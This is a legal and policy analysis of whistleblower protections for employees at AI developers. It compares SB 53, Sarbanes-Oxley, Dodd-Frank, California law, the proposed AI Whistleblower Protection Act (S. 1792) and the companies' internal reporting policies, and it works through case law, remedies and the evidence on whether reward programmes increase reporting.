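An engineer who has seen the test logs will nearly always have reasonable cause, so the mismatch mostly affects people with second-hand information. Letting these people use the channel is sensible because the company can check a rumour much more easily than they can. Protecting them when they use it would also be sensible.

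Employees who aren't covered have no right under SB 53 to use the channel. If the company lets them use it, § 1102.5 should protect them when they report violations.

### Audit committees at listed companies

Listed companies have had to provide a narrower channel for much longer. Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the audit committee, the directors who oversee a company's accounts, to have procedures for handling complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing. These procedures must let employees raise concerns about accounting or auditing confidentially and anonymously. The committee's members must be independent of management, although a newly listed company such as Anthropic has up to a year to comply fully.

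SB 53's channel suits safety reports much better than section 301's. None of the three memos is about accounting, and after the SolarWinds ruling it would be hard to present even the security memo as a complaint about accounting controls. SB 53 also entitles the reporter to updates, whereas section 301 doesn't require the company to answer her.

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act puts independent directors in charge of a company's complaints process, while California's SB 53 lets managers handle reports and inform the directors afterwards. Congress had good reason to involve directors after Enron, where senior executives had taken part in the fraud. Safety staff at AI developers face a similar problem, because the executives who would handle a complaint about a rushed release may have approved that release.

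### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, is public and covers a wide range of "AI safety concerns", including noncompliance with the company's safety framework, insufficient safeguards, weak monitoring and "gaps in alignment, red-teaming, or launch processes". All three memos would probably qualify. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, which it defines as having a reasonable belief. The promise therefore might not cover someone who passes on a rumour either.

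OpenAI handles safety concerns less formally than misconduct. When someone reports misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge it within two business days, assigns an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. It may also check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes. When someone reports a safety concern, the compliance team asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may then take the matter to senior leaders or a board committee, but OpenAI says this is not "a formal investigation". The team could therefore close the release memo case after confirming that senior managers knew about the shortened tests and decided to launch anyway.

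OpenAI might properly investigate the risk memo, because it counts violations of AI safety law as misconduct. But it also lists noncompliance with its framework as a safety concern, so it isn't clear which process would apply. The engineer would be wise to write that the skipped tests may break the law.

Contractors can use OpenAI's channels, but they must report to their own employer first unless the concern involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency. The policy also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. OpenAI made a similar accusation against three safety researchers when it dismissed them in October 2026.

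Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers only suspected breaches of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and the company has unpublished policies for other misconduct, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Employees can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside company, and research partners apparently can too. The whistleblowing policy adds to SB 53, which doesn't enforce the voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

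The reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they concern that officer. Under an earlier version of the scaling policy, the officer's duties included approving decisions to train and deploy models (Stelling, Murray et al., *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). If the officer still approves those decisions, an engineer who complains about a rushed release may be writing to one of the people who approved it.

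### The policies that outsiders cannot read

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by late January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had a policy but kept it private (see the institute's *Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). SB 53 requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, but it does not require them to publish their reporting channels' rules.

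The best available comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), which scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items in November 2025. The table combines some of those scores with AIWI's findings on what the companies had published by January 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy published | Yes | In part | No | No | No |
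| Covers poor risk management, pressure to deploy and weak security | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Covers contractors, former staff and others | 3 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Anonymous two-way reporting | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Impartial recipient | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Right to appeal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Results published | No | No | No | No | No |
| Overall score | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The scores rest partly on what companies told the institute about themselves. Anthropic described its policy in a survey before it had published any of it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Such self-reporting may explain how Google DeepMind, with no public policy, scored slightly higher than OpenAI. Google DeepMind had scored only 1.54 in the institute's July 2025 analysis, and it is hard to tell how much of the rise reflects a better policy rather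 than fuller disclosure. The July analysis also gave 8.35 to ISO 37002, an international standard for whistleblowing systems, and no AI company has come close.

### What other reviewers found

Seven experts graded companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), using evidence collected up to 3 June. On governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. These grades reflect each company's legal structure and record with whistleblowers as well as its whistleblowing policy. The index calls the quality of Meta's policy reasonable but says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. In 2025, for example, Meta persuaded an arbitrator to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive, from promoting her critical memoir.

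Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, not their whistleblowing policies, against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On "speak-up culture", Anthropic scored 90%, xAI 75% and OpenAI 25%, while most other companies scored 10% or less.

xAI did well in this study and badly in the Future of Life Institute's because it promised in its framework to protect people who report noncompliance. OpenAI lost marks because it made no promise against retaliation in its framework, although it makes one in its *Raising Concerns Policy*. Neither score shows how the companies actually treat people who report problems.

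AIWI reviewed OpenAI's policy in more detail and found, in a preliminary assessment, that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. One improvement was a larger role for the compliance team. Reports had previously gone through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company if the whistleblower sued (Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*). But AIWI couldn't tell how independent the compliance team was, and it found no right to appeal.

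It also found no explicit commitment to SB 53's monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors, or to a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do these things without mentioning them in the policy, and it must comply with SB 53 either way.

AIWI suggests that OpenAI may regard all its employees as covered employees under SB 53, since it lets all of them use the anonymous channel. But the company could still argue in court that a particular engineer wasn't covered.

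### Can an employee enforce the promise in court?

An employee who sues with only the company's policy to rely on will probably lose. AIWI notes that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they do so explicitly and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. In *Lobosco v. New York Telephone* (2001), New York's highest court rejected a claim by a man whose employer had promised in its employee manual not to punish people for reporting misconduct, but had also stated there that the manual wasn't a contract.

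California's courts are somewhat more open to such claims. In *Foley v. Interactive Data* (1988), a manager said he was fired after telling his employer that the FBI was investigating his new supervisor for embezzlement. The state's Supreme Court let him argue that the company's assurances and written guidelines implied a promise not to fire him without good cause. But in *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), the court indicated that a signed at-will employment agreement normally defeats such a promise, and these agreements are standard at American technology companies.

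The policy can still help an employee who has a claim under a whistleblower statute. In *Earl v. Nielsen Media Research* (2011), an age discrimination case, the Ninth Circuit held that an employer's departure from its usual procedures can be evidence that its stated reason for a dismissal is false. So if OpenAI skipped its normal steps when it fired someone who had raised a concern, she could cite that as evidence in her claim.

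The promise is stronger if it appears in the company's SB 53 framework, which the Attorney General can enforce. A colleague who saw the company break the promise could also make a protected report about it. Stelling and colleagues caution that it is unclear what counts as a violation of a framework. No court seems to have decided whether breaking a promise about the treatment of staff would count.

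A developer could remove most of this doubt by putting the promise in its employment contracts. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have instead lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did support SB 53, according to the California Assembly's analysis.

### Does internal reporting work?

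AIWI cites figures suggesting that internal reporting is risky. In 75% of successful whistleblower cases at the SEC, the person had first reported internally, but the same was true in 95% of the retaliation cases the agency documented. The two figures probably describe different groups, so comparing them is only suggestive. If the groups were the same, people who reported internally would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who didn't. Some difference is likely, since a company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

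There is better evidence that companies with active reporting systems have fewer legal problems. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) used records of more than a million reports from over 900 listed American companies. The records came from NAVEX, which also provides Anthropic's anonymous channel. They compared the number of reports each company received, allowing for its size and other characteristics, with the fines and lawsuits it later faced.

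Companies with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits and paid less in fines and settlements. In a 2018 summary of the research for *Harvard Business Review*, Stubben and Welch reported 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years. These figures compare an average company with one that used its reporting system one standard deviation more, which would put it in roughly the top sixth.

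Internal reports could reduce lawsuits because managers who learn of a problem early can fix it before anyone sues. But Stubben and Welch didn't assign companies to receive more or fewer reports, so they couldn't rule out other explanations. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer rules. Managers might also use early warnings to settle quietly or hide a problem rather than fix it. Still, more misconduct should produce both more reports and more lawsuits, so their finding that companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits is some evidence that reporting systems help.

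The result may not apply to AI safety. Lawsuits and fines are a poor measure of risks that few laws cover, and a developer could ignore every memo about a release for years without being sued or fined. A better test would compare what employees reported with what the company changed and how it later treated those employees. According to AIWI, Anthropic has informally given METR some information about how its channel is used and has promised to monitor the channel, but none of the five companies regularly publishes such results.

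## What can a punished employee recover, and do stronger remedies bring more reports?

An engineer who loses her job for raising concerns in a memo usually can't enforce her company's promise not to retaliate, so she has to seek compensation under statutes. These laws differ in how long she has to complain, what she must prove and how her losses are calculated. At AI developers, much of the loss is in equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44% to 57% of it in equity.

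### A Sarbanes-Oxley claim from dismissal to trial

Suppose a listed developer fires the engineer a month after she sends her manager the risk memo pointing out that the company had told investors it ran all five tests. Under the *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, she has 180 days from the dismissal, or from learning of it, to complain to the Labor Department. Paul Somers missed this deadline in his dispute with Digital Realty.

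OSHA investigates the complaint for the Department of Labor, using the procedure in an aviation law, 49 U.S.C. § 42121. If it finds reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated, it can order the company to reinstate the employee, and the order applies even while the company contests it. Federal judges disagree about whether they can enforce this preliminary order, so a company that defies it may still keep the employee out. Either side can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, then appeal to the Administrative Review Board and finally to a federal appeals court.

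She can also take her case to a federal district court if the department has issued no final decision after 180 days and she didn't cause the delay in bad faith. The case starts over there, and either side can demand a jury. The company can't force her into arbitration, because Sarbanes-Oxley voids any agreement to arbitrate that she signed before the dispute.

At trial, the employee has to show it is more likely than not that the Act protected her report, that the company knew about it, that the company then acted against her, and that the report was a "contributing factor" in that action, though not necessarily the main reason. If she succeeds, the company can still win by proving with "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have done the same without the report. This means showing that its claim is highly probable, which is much harder than showing it is more likely than not.

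If the company says it fired her for sending customer data to her private email account, she can pass the first stage even if that was a bigger reason than her memo. The company then has to show that it would have fired her for sending the data even if she had never written the memo. If three colleagues did the same thing last year and got warnings, the company will probably lose.

### *Murray v. UBS* and what followed

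Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, and SEC rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. In the winter of 2011 to 2012 he twice told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant his reports. The supervisor had recently given him a strong review but now recommended removing him, and UBS fired him within weeks of the second complaint. A jury awarded him $903,300.

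The Second Circuit threw out the verdict in 2022 because the trial judge hadn't told the jury that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in February 2024. According to the official summary in Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), an employer that treats a whistleblower worse because of the report has broken the law even if it acted without animosity. The ruling helps safety staff, because a manager may like an engineer and still remove her so that a launch can go ahead.

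UBS then objected to the jury instructions. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire Murray. In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), two of the three Second Circuit judges held that this was too loose, because the report must actually help cause the dismissal. They thought jurors might have found UBS liable because whistleblowing generally tends to get people fired, or because of an effect that didn't make the dismissal more likely, such as UBS asking a lawyer about the risk of a lawsuit before going ahead. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the ruling threw out both the verdict and $1.77 million in legal fees.

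Judge Myrna Pérez dissented, arguing that no reasonable juror would have understood the instruction in either of those ways. Her argument seems stronger, since Murray's lawyers had never suggested to the jury that either kind of effect was enough. But the trial judge had called the case one of the closest she had seen, so a few words in the instruction might have affected the verdict.

Murray asked the Supreme Court to review his case again. In his petition, *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2025), he counted eight federal circuits that used the broader definition. The Second Circuit had said that most of those cases concerned other statutes and that none was about how to instruct a jury. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 24 November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*. This left Murray without a verdict nearly fourteen years after his dismissal, despite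 his earlier win in the Supreme Court.

The narrower definition binds federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Most large AI developers are in the Ninth Circuit, where the appeals court has used the broader definition in a railroad case. An engineer there still needs evidence about her own dismissal, and the best evidence is often a good performance review from shortly before the memo.

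### What each law offers

The table compares the main remedies, using the AI Whistleblower Protection Act as the US Congress printed it in May 2025.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank | California law | S. 1792, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the claim starts | Labor Department | Federal court | State court or Labor Commissioner | Labor Department |
| Time limit | 180 days | Three years from learning the facts or six from the retaliation, never more than ten | Generally three years to sue | As Dodd-Frank for lawsuits, unclear for the first complaint |
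| Reinstatement | Yes | Yes | Possible | Yes |
| Back pay | Single | Double | Single | Double |
| Other damages | Special damages, such as harm to reputation | None listed except legal costs | Yes, and sometimes punitive damages | Compensatory damages |
| Penalty for retaliation | None | None specific to retaliation | Up to $10,000 | None |
| Jury trial | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, in court | Yes |
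| Forced arbitration | Banned | Courts have allowed it | Often allowed | Banned |

Employees of developers that sell to the government can also recover double back pay and special damages under the False Claims Act, and back pay and compensatory damages under the two contractor statutes.

California uses the same two stages of proof as Sarbanes-Oxley, both for reports of violations and for covered employees' reports of danger. It also presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected acts, though the employer can rebut this. The presumption is in § 98.6 of the Labor Code, which extends to conduct covered by the chapter containing § 1102.5. SB 53 put its danger clause in a different chapter, so the presumption may not apply to a covered employee who reported only a danger.

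SB 53 lets a covered employee ask a court for an injunction to protect her while her case is pending. That could matter more than damages to someone on a work visa. An H-1B visa holder who loses her job usually has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country, and back pay awarded three years later won't undo a departure. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add injunctions to S. 1792 and to treat the withdrawal of visa sponsorship as retaliation. The bill already gives OSHA the power to order early reinstatement, as the aviation law does, but the same doubts about enforcing such orders apply.

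Under S. 1792, a worker can sue only after complaining to the Labor Department, and the aviation procedure the bill borrows for those complaints allows 90 days to file. Congress replaced that deadline with 180 days in Sarbanes-Oxley, but S. 1792 does not. Gitau and colleagues list a limit of up to six years among the bill's terms, but that limit applies to lawsuits, so a worker who relied on it could lose her claim after 90 days. The bill also applies the "contributing factor" test to complaints at the department without repeating it for lawsuits. A judge would probably apply the test there too, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to the bill.

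None of these laws sets a fine for retaliation that would be serious for a large developer. According to the Institute for Law & AI, California's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, while other violations of SB 53 carry penalties of up to $1 million. The maximum fine for skipping promised tests could therefore be a hundred times the maximum for firing the engineer who reported it. Retaliation can be a federal crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, but only if the employee gave truthful information about a federal offence to a law enforcement officer. Gitau and colleagues propose civil penalties of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue per violation, so the maximum would be at least $5 million for a company above SB 53's revenue threshold.

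### A worked example

Suppose the engineer earned $400,000 a year and had $2 million in unvested equity, meaning shares that she would have received evenly over four years if she had stayed. She is out of work for 18 months and then wins her case. The share price hasn't changed. This example excludes interest, tax, legal fees and damages for distress.

She has lost $600,000 in salary. Another $750,000 in shares would have vested while she was out of work, and the remaining $1.25 million would have vested later, so her total loss is up to $2.6 million. The table shows what she would recover as a court counts more of the equity, assuming the shares from the first 18 months count as back pay.

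| Law | Salary only | With shares from the 18 months | With the rest of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | $600,000 | $1.35 million | $2.6 million |
| Dodd-Frank | $1.2 million | $2.7 million | $3.95 million, if she gets her job back |
| California law | $600,000 | $1.35 million | $2.6 million |
| S. 1792 | $1.2 million | $2.7 million | $3.95 million |

California's penalty could add $10,000. Only the first column is reasonably safe, because the statutes don't mention equity and, according to Gitau and colleagues, the case law on unvested equity is limited and contested.

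Her recovery depends heavily on whether a court treats the $750,000 in shares as back pay. If it does, Dodd-Frank doubles that amount to $1.5 million. If it doesn't, she may get nothing for the shares, because Dodd-Frank lists no other damages that would clearly cover them. Under S. 1792, a court that didn't treat the shares as back pay could still count them once as compensatory damages, for a total of $1.95 million. The classification matters less under Sarbanes-Oxley, which provides "all relief necessary to make the employee whole". That wording gives her a good argument for the entire $2.6 million.

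Gitau and colleagues also cite *Shah v. Skillz*, a 2024 California case which held that stock options are not wages. The employee could still claim contract damages for his options, but the ruling would help an employer argue that equity isn't back pay either.

The remaining $1.25 million is the most speculative part. If the company takes her back and restores the grant, the shares vest as planned. If the two sides can no longer work together, a court may award her money for future losses instead, but it will consider whether she would have stayed another two and a half years and what she receives from her next employer. It must also choose a date for valuing the shares, and that choice can greatly change the award if the company went public in the meantime.

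Eighteen months is a long time for a skilled AI engineer to be out of work. Courts deduct what she earns elsewhere from back pay, so if she found an equally paid job after three months, her lost salary would be $100,000, and doubling it would add only $100,000 more. She might still have lost most of her $2 million in shares. Doubling back pay therefore gives the least help to employees who are most in demand at other companies. Gitau and colleagues suggest including equity in the bill's definition of back pay, which looks like the most useful change to its remedies. Even then, shares that would have vested after the judgment would need a separate rule.

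Kokotajlo's equity at OpenAI was worth about as much as the engineer's, but his had already vested. Gitau and colleagues think S. 1792 would probably let an employee recover vested shares that a company took in retaliation.

### How often do complaints succeed?

From fiscal year 2018 to 2023, OSHA recorded 803 outcomes of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints. It found in the employee's favour in 9 (about 1%) and dismissed 466 (58%). Another 156 (19%) ended in settlements. Employees took 89 cases (11%) to federal court and withdrew 83 (10%). These are the newest full figures, as 2023 was still the latest year on OSHA's *Data and Statistics* page in May 2026.

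So about one complaint in five brought the employee something. In 2009, GAO found a similar rate across all the whistleblower laws OSHA enforced. Whistleblowers got a favourable outcome in roughly 19% to 21% of complaints, nearly always through a settlement.

The 1% figure makes these claims look more hopeless than they are. OSHA's totals leave out the outcomes of the 89 cases that went to court, and lawyers may prefer to take strong, valuable claims there. Some dismissed complaints were surely weak or came from people the Act doesn't cover. But the settlement figures may make the system look better than it is, because they omit how much anyone received.

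Some awards are large. EHS Daily Advisor reported that OSHA ordered the bank Wells Fargo to pay a whistleblower $22 million. In another Sarbanes-Oxley case, OSHA ordered ExxonMobil to reinstate two employees whom the company suspected of leaking information to the Wall Street Journal. Employers can contest such orders, so the employees may not have received what OSHA ordered.

A low chance of winning reduces the value of even a generous remedy. If the engineer in the example thinks she has one chance in five of recovering her full $2.6 million under Sarbanes-Oxley, her claim is worth $520,000 on average. At the same odds, the $3.95 million under S. 1792 is worth $790,000. To offset those odds fully, a law would have to pay her five times her loss. Her chances may be much better than one in five if she has a dated memo and a good review, but she has to decide whether to send the memo before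 she knows how the company will respond.

### The SEC's awards

Unlike compensation, a reward doesn't require the whistleblower to have suffered retaliation. Under Dodd-Frank, the SEC pays people who voluntarily give it original information that leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in sanctions. They receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. If an engineer's tip had led to the $35 million settlement with Activision Blizzard over its disclosure controls, she could have received $3.5 million to $10.5 million.

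The SEC's annual report for fiscal 2024 shows $255 million in awards to 47 people. Its largest single award, in 2023, was $279 million.

No American AI safety statute offers anything similar. An AI engineer can earn an SEC award only if the safety failure is also a securities violation, and she would earn nothing for reporting the release memo. Under SB 53, the person who reported a violation gets no share of the penalty. Adding a share would achieve little by itself, because 10% to 30% of a $1 million penalty is $100,000 to $300,000, less than the example engineer's annual salary. It would also pay nothing for reporting a danger when nobody had broken a law, since there would be no penalty to share.

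The closest proposal concerns AI chips. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed on 20 May 2026, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected from companies that break export controls. It would also entitle them to double back pay if their employer retaliates (Congressional Record, 2026). It would not reward someone for reporting that a model trained on smuggled chips was untested.

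### Do rewards expose or prevent more fraud?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the frauds that the company's own management didn't reveal, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC.

In 82% of the cases in which the employee's name was known, the employee alleged that the company had responded by firing them, forcing them out or significantly changing their duties. The figure is based on the employees' own accounts. It excludes people who stayed anonymous, who may have fared better, and employees who kept quiet after seeing what happened to colleagues.

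Dyck and colleagues then compared health care with other industries. Health care companies get much of their money from the government, so their employees can often earn a share of the money recovered under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% elsewhere. This fits the idea that financial rewards encourage reporting. But the sample contained few health care frauds, and false billing may be easier for ordinary employees to see than false accounts.

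*Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, 2022) found that the likelihood of accounting fraud fell by roughly 12% to 22% at companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards, relative to companies that state laws had already exposed to them. Dodd-Frank applied to all listed companies at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Berger and Lee instead used state laws that already rewarded people for exposing frauds against the state, including frauds that cost its pension funds money. Companies whose shares those funds held had therefore faced this risk before 2010, and Dodd-Frank made a bigger change for the others.

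This is better evidence of cause than a comparison between industries. However, nobody can count undetected frauds directly, and the two groups of companies may have differed in other ways. Dodd-Frank also introduced awards and double back pay together, so the study can't separate the effect of awards from that of protection.

The effect of rewards at an AI developer is harder to predict, because accounting fraud is illegal and leaves records, while many safety failures are not crimes and are hard to value in money. Safety staff may also care more about the danger than about money. In survey experiments with more than 2,000 people, reported in *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel found that rewards can be unnecessary, or even counterproductive, where misconduct already offends people's sense of right and wrong. For such people, a law that replaced lost equity might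 encourage more reports than a reward would, because it would remove a reason for silence without suggesting that they spoke up for profit.

### Weak claims and bypassed managers

Employers object that rewards attract people who have poor evidence but hope to be paid anyway. Some people certainly do file such tips. The SEC received 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024, and two people submitted more than 14,000 of them.

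Better rewards don't seem to lower the quality of lawsuits. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos studied this in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), using appeals court rulings that changed how much whistleblowers could expect from False Claims Act cases in different parts of the country. Where the incentives grew stronger, people filed more lawsuits. The government also spent longer investigating them and joined a larger share, and a larger share ended in settlements. If the extra lawsuits had mostly lacked merit, those shares should have fallen. But filing a lawsuit takes a lawyer and considerable effort, so the result may not hold for tips that take minutes to send.

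To discourage reports that aren't credible, the chips bill limits awards to information submitted under penalty of perjury and lets the Commerce Department bar people who repeatedly send such reports.

The evidence is weak for the other complaint, that employees will go straight to the government and deprive the company of a chance to fix the problem. By AIWI's figures, most people in successful SEC cases had reported internally first. The SEC encourages internal reporting by considering cooperation with internal systems when it sets an award. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC also treats her as having reported to it on the date of her internal report.

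Dodd-Frank protects employees from retaliation only once they write to the SEC, which pushes them to report there rather than internally. Congress could correct that by also protecting internal reports, as S. 1792 would, without changing the whistleblower awards.

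## What would the federal proposals change?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) would protect AI workers in every state when they report a serious danger, even if nobody has broken a law. Other proposals in Congress would mainly put new duties on developers, which would give employees more violations to report. None of the proposals was law in early December 2026.

### Who and what S. 1792 covers

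The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Unlike SB 53, it sets no threshold for a developer's revenue or computing power, and it protects workers regardless of their job. A salesperson who learns that nobody ran a test has the same rights as the evaluator who should have run it. The bill defines an employer as anyone in commerce who pays a person for work, so a nurse could probably use it against a hospital that relies on a dangerous diagnostic model.

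The bill works less well for outside testers. It covers a freelancer whom the developer pays directly, but an evaluator on the staff of a testing firm may not be protected if she warns the developer's safety team about a danger, because the bill lists no private recipients for reports outside her own employer. She would be safer telling a government agency or her boss at the firm. Even then, the developer could probably end the firm's contract. Gitau and colleagues name contracted evaluators among the witnesses whom the bill may leave unprotected.

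Within government, S. 1792 would protect reports to the "appropriate regulatory official", the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Sarbanes-Oxley lists only federal agencies, but S. 1792 leaves out the word "federal", so a report to California's Attorney General should qualify. A report to a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR would not.

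The worker may report an AI security vulnerability or an "AI violation". An AI violation can be a breach of any federal law or rule "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. Read literally, that includes unpaid overtime at a company that is training a model, though a court might well read it more narrowly. Breaches of state law don't count, so the definition doesn't cover an engineer's report that her company broke its SB 53 framework. In California she can rely on § 1102.5 instead, but a colleague in the company's Seattle office might have no protection for the same report.

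The bill also counts as an AI violation "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. This danger-based protection has no minimum number of deaths.

This clause protects reports of a failure to respond to a danger, though supporters usually describe it as protecting reports of the danger itself. Suppose an engineer discovers that a model gives effective help with a biological weapon and immediately tells her manager. If the company fires her the same day, before it has had time to respond badly, its lawyers could argue that she had no failure to report. Most judges would probably resist that argument, since it would punish the employees who report fastest, and she could reply that releasing the model without a safeguard was already a failure. Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports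 of the danger itself, as SB 53 does for covered employees.

### How courts read "substantial and specific danger"

Congress first used the phrase for federal employees in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, so there are decades of rulings on it. The Merit Systems Protection Board, a federal agency that hears these employees' appeals, decides most of the cases. The Federal Circuit, a specialised appeals court, has reviewed many of the Board's decisions.

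The leading case concerns Teresa Chambers, the chief of the United States Park Police. In 2003 she told the *Washington Post* that her force was too small. Among other things, she said that the Baltimore-Washington Parkway often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four, and that accidents there had increased. The Interior Department dismissed her. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit told the Board to consider three things:

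- how likely the harm is, because a danger that arises only under speculative or improbable conditions doesn't qualify
- how soon the harm may come, because a danger in the near future counts for much more than a distant one
- how bad the harm would be

The court treated likelihood and timing as evidence that the danger was specific, and severity as evidence that it was substantial. When the case came back in 2010, the court ruled that her statements about the parkway were protected. She had named a place, a missing safeguard and a kind of accident that was already happening.

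Vaguer warnings have failed to win protection. In *Sazinski v. Department of Housing and Urban Development* (1997), the Board refused to protect reports of a "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril" that involves no particular person, place or thing. In *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999), a prison psychologist had complained about his prison's arrangements for suicidal inmates. Suicide is a serious harm, but the Federal Circuit ruled against him because it thought the danger too speculative.

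Sayidali and colleagues are therefore right that an employee doesn't have to wait for a catastrophe, or even predict one. But the rulings support the worry that many AI risks are too indefinite to qualify. The Labor Department and the ordinary federal courts would hear claims under S. 1792, and the Federal Circuit's rulings wouldn't bind them. They would still probably start from those rulings, since Congress would be borrowing a phrase with a settled meaning. The bill's words "may pose" would help the employee somewhat, and she would need only a reasonable belief.

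### The risk memo and the release memo

The risk memo, which reports two missing tests and incomplete monitoring, is more like the psychologist's complaint than Chambers'. As written, it would probably fail the danger test because it identifies missing safeguards but not what is likely to go wrong without them. The broken promise violates only state law, so the memo would also fail the other half of the definition unless the company had deceived customers, investors or a federal agency.

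The engineer could bring the memo much closer to what Chambers said by answering the court's three questions. Suppose one skipped test measures whether the model can find and exploit flaws in hospital software. She could write that the previous model succeeded in 40% of attempts, that the new one is more capable, that customers will have it next week, and that the monitoring wouldn't catch an attack. She doesn't have to show that an attack would hurt more than 50 people. She can then cite the skipped test and the poor monitoring as the failure to respond to the danger.

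The release memo is weaker under the same standard, because unreliable results are not in themselves a danger to anyone. The company can also say that it responded by running all five tests. If the engineer has partial results that were getting steadily worse when managers stopped the test, she has evidence of the danger's likelihood, and the imminent launch is evidence of its timing. She can then use the word "appropriately" to argue that stopping the test at that moment was the wrong response.

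So S. 1792 would most help an engineer who has found something alarming, and would do little for one who knows only that her company didn't test for dangers. That seems a weakness in this industry, where tests are done partly to discover whether a danger exists. Congress could partly correct it by protecting reports of violations of state AI law, or by creating federal duties to test.

### The bill's progress

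Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced S. 1792 on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. The sponsors were thinking partly of OpenAI's exit agreements. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, 2025) says that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage people from talking to the federal government. The House has a companion bill, H.R. 3460.

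The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has wide support outside Congress. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, lists supporters including the National Employment Law Project, Public Knowledge and the Anti-Fraud Coalition. OnLabor prefers the bill to SB 53 because it protects more people and a wider range of disclosures while still respecting employers' legitimate interests. On Lawfare's *A Right to Warn*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said he saw no giveaway to industry in the bill and thought its worst fault might be that it doesn't go far enough.

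Despite this support, the bill has made little progress. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the day it was introduced. The bill-tracking site PolicySoup lists it as still in committee and shows no congressional activity linked to it.

#### The defence bill

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons also offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment improves on S. 1792 by covering contractors as well as employees. But S. 1792 already covers independent contractors, so the amendment would add coverage only if it reached further, for instance to the staff of evaluation firms.

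Senators file far more amendments to this bill than they vote on. The Congressional Record for 24 June lists dozens as "ordered to lie on the table", meaning they were waiting for possible action.

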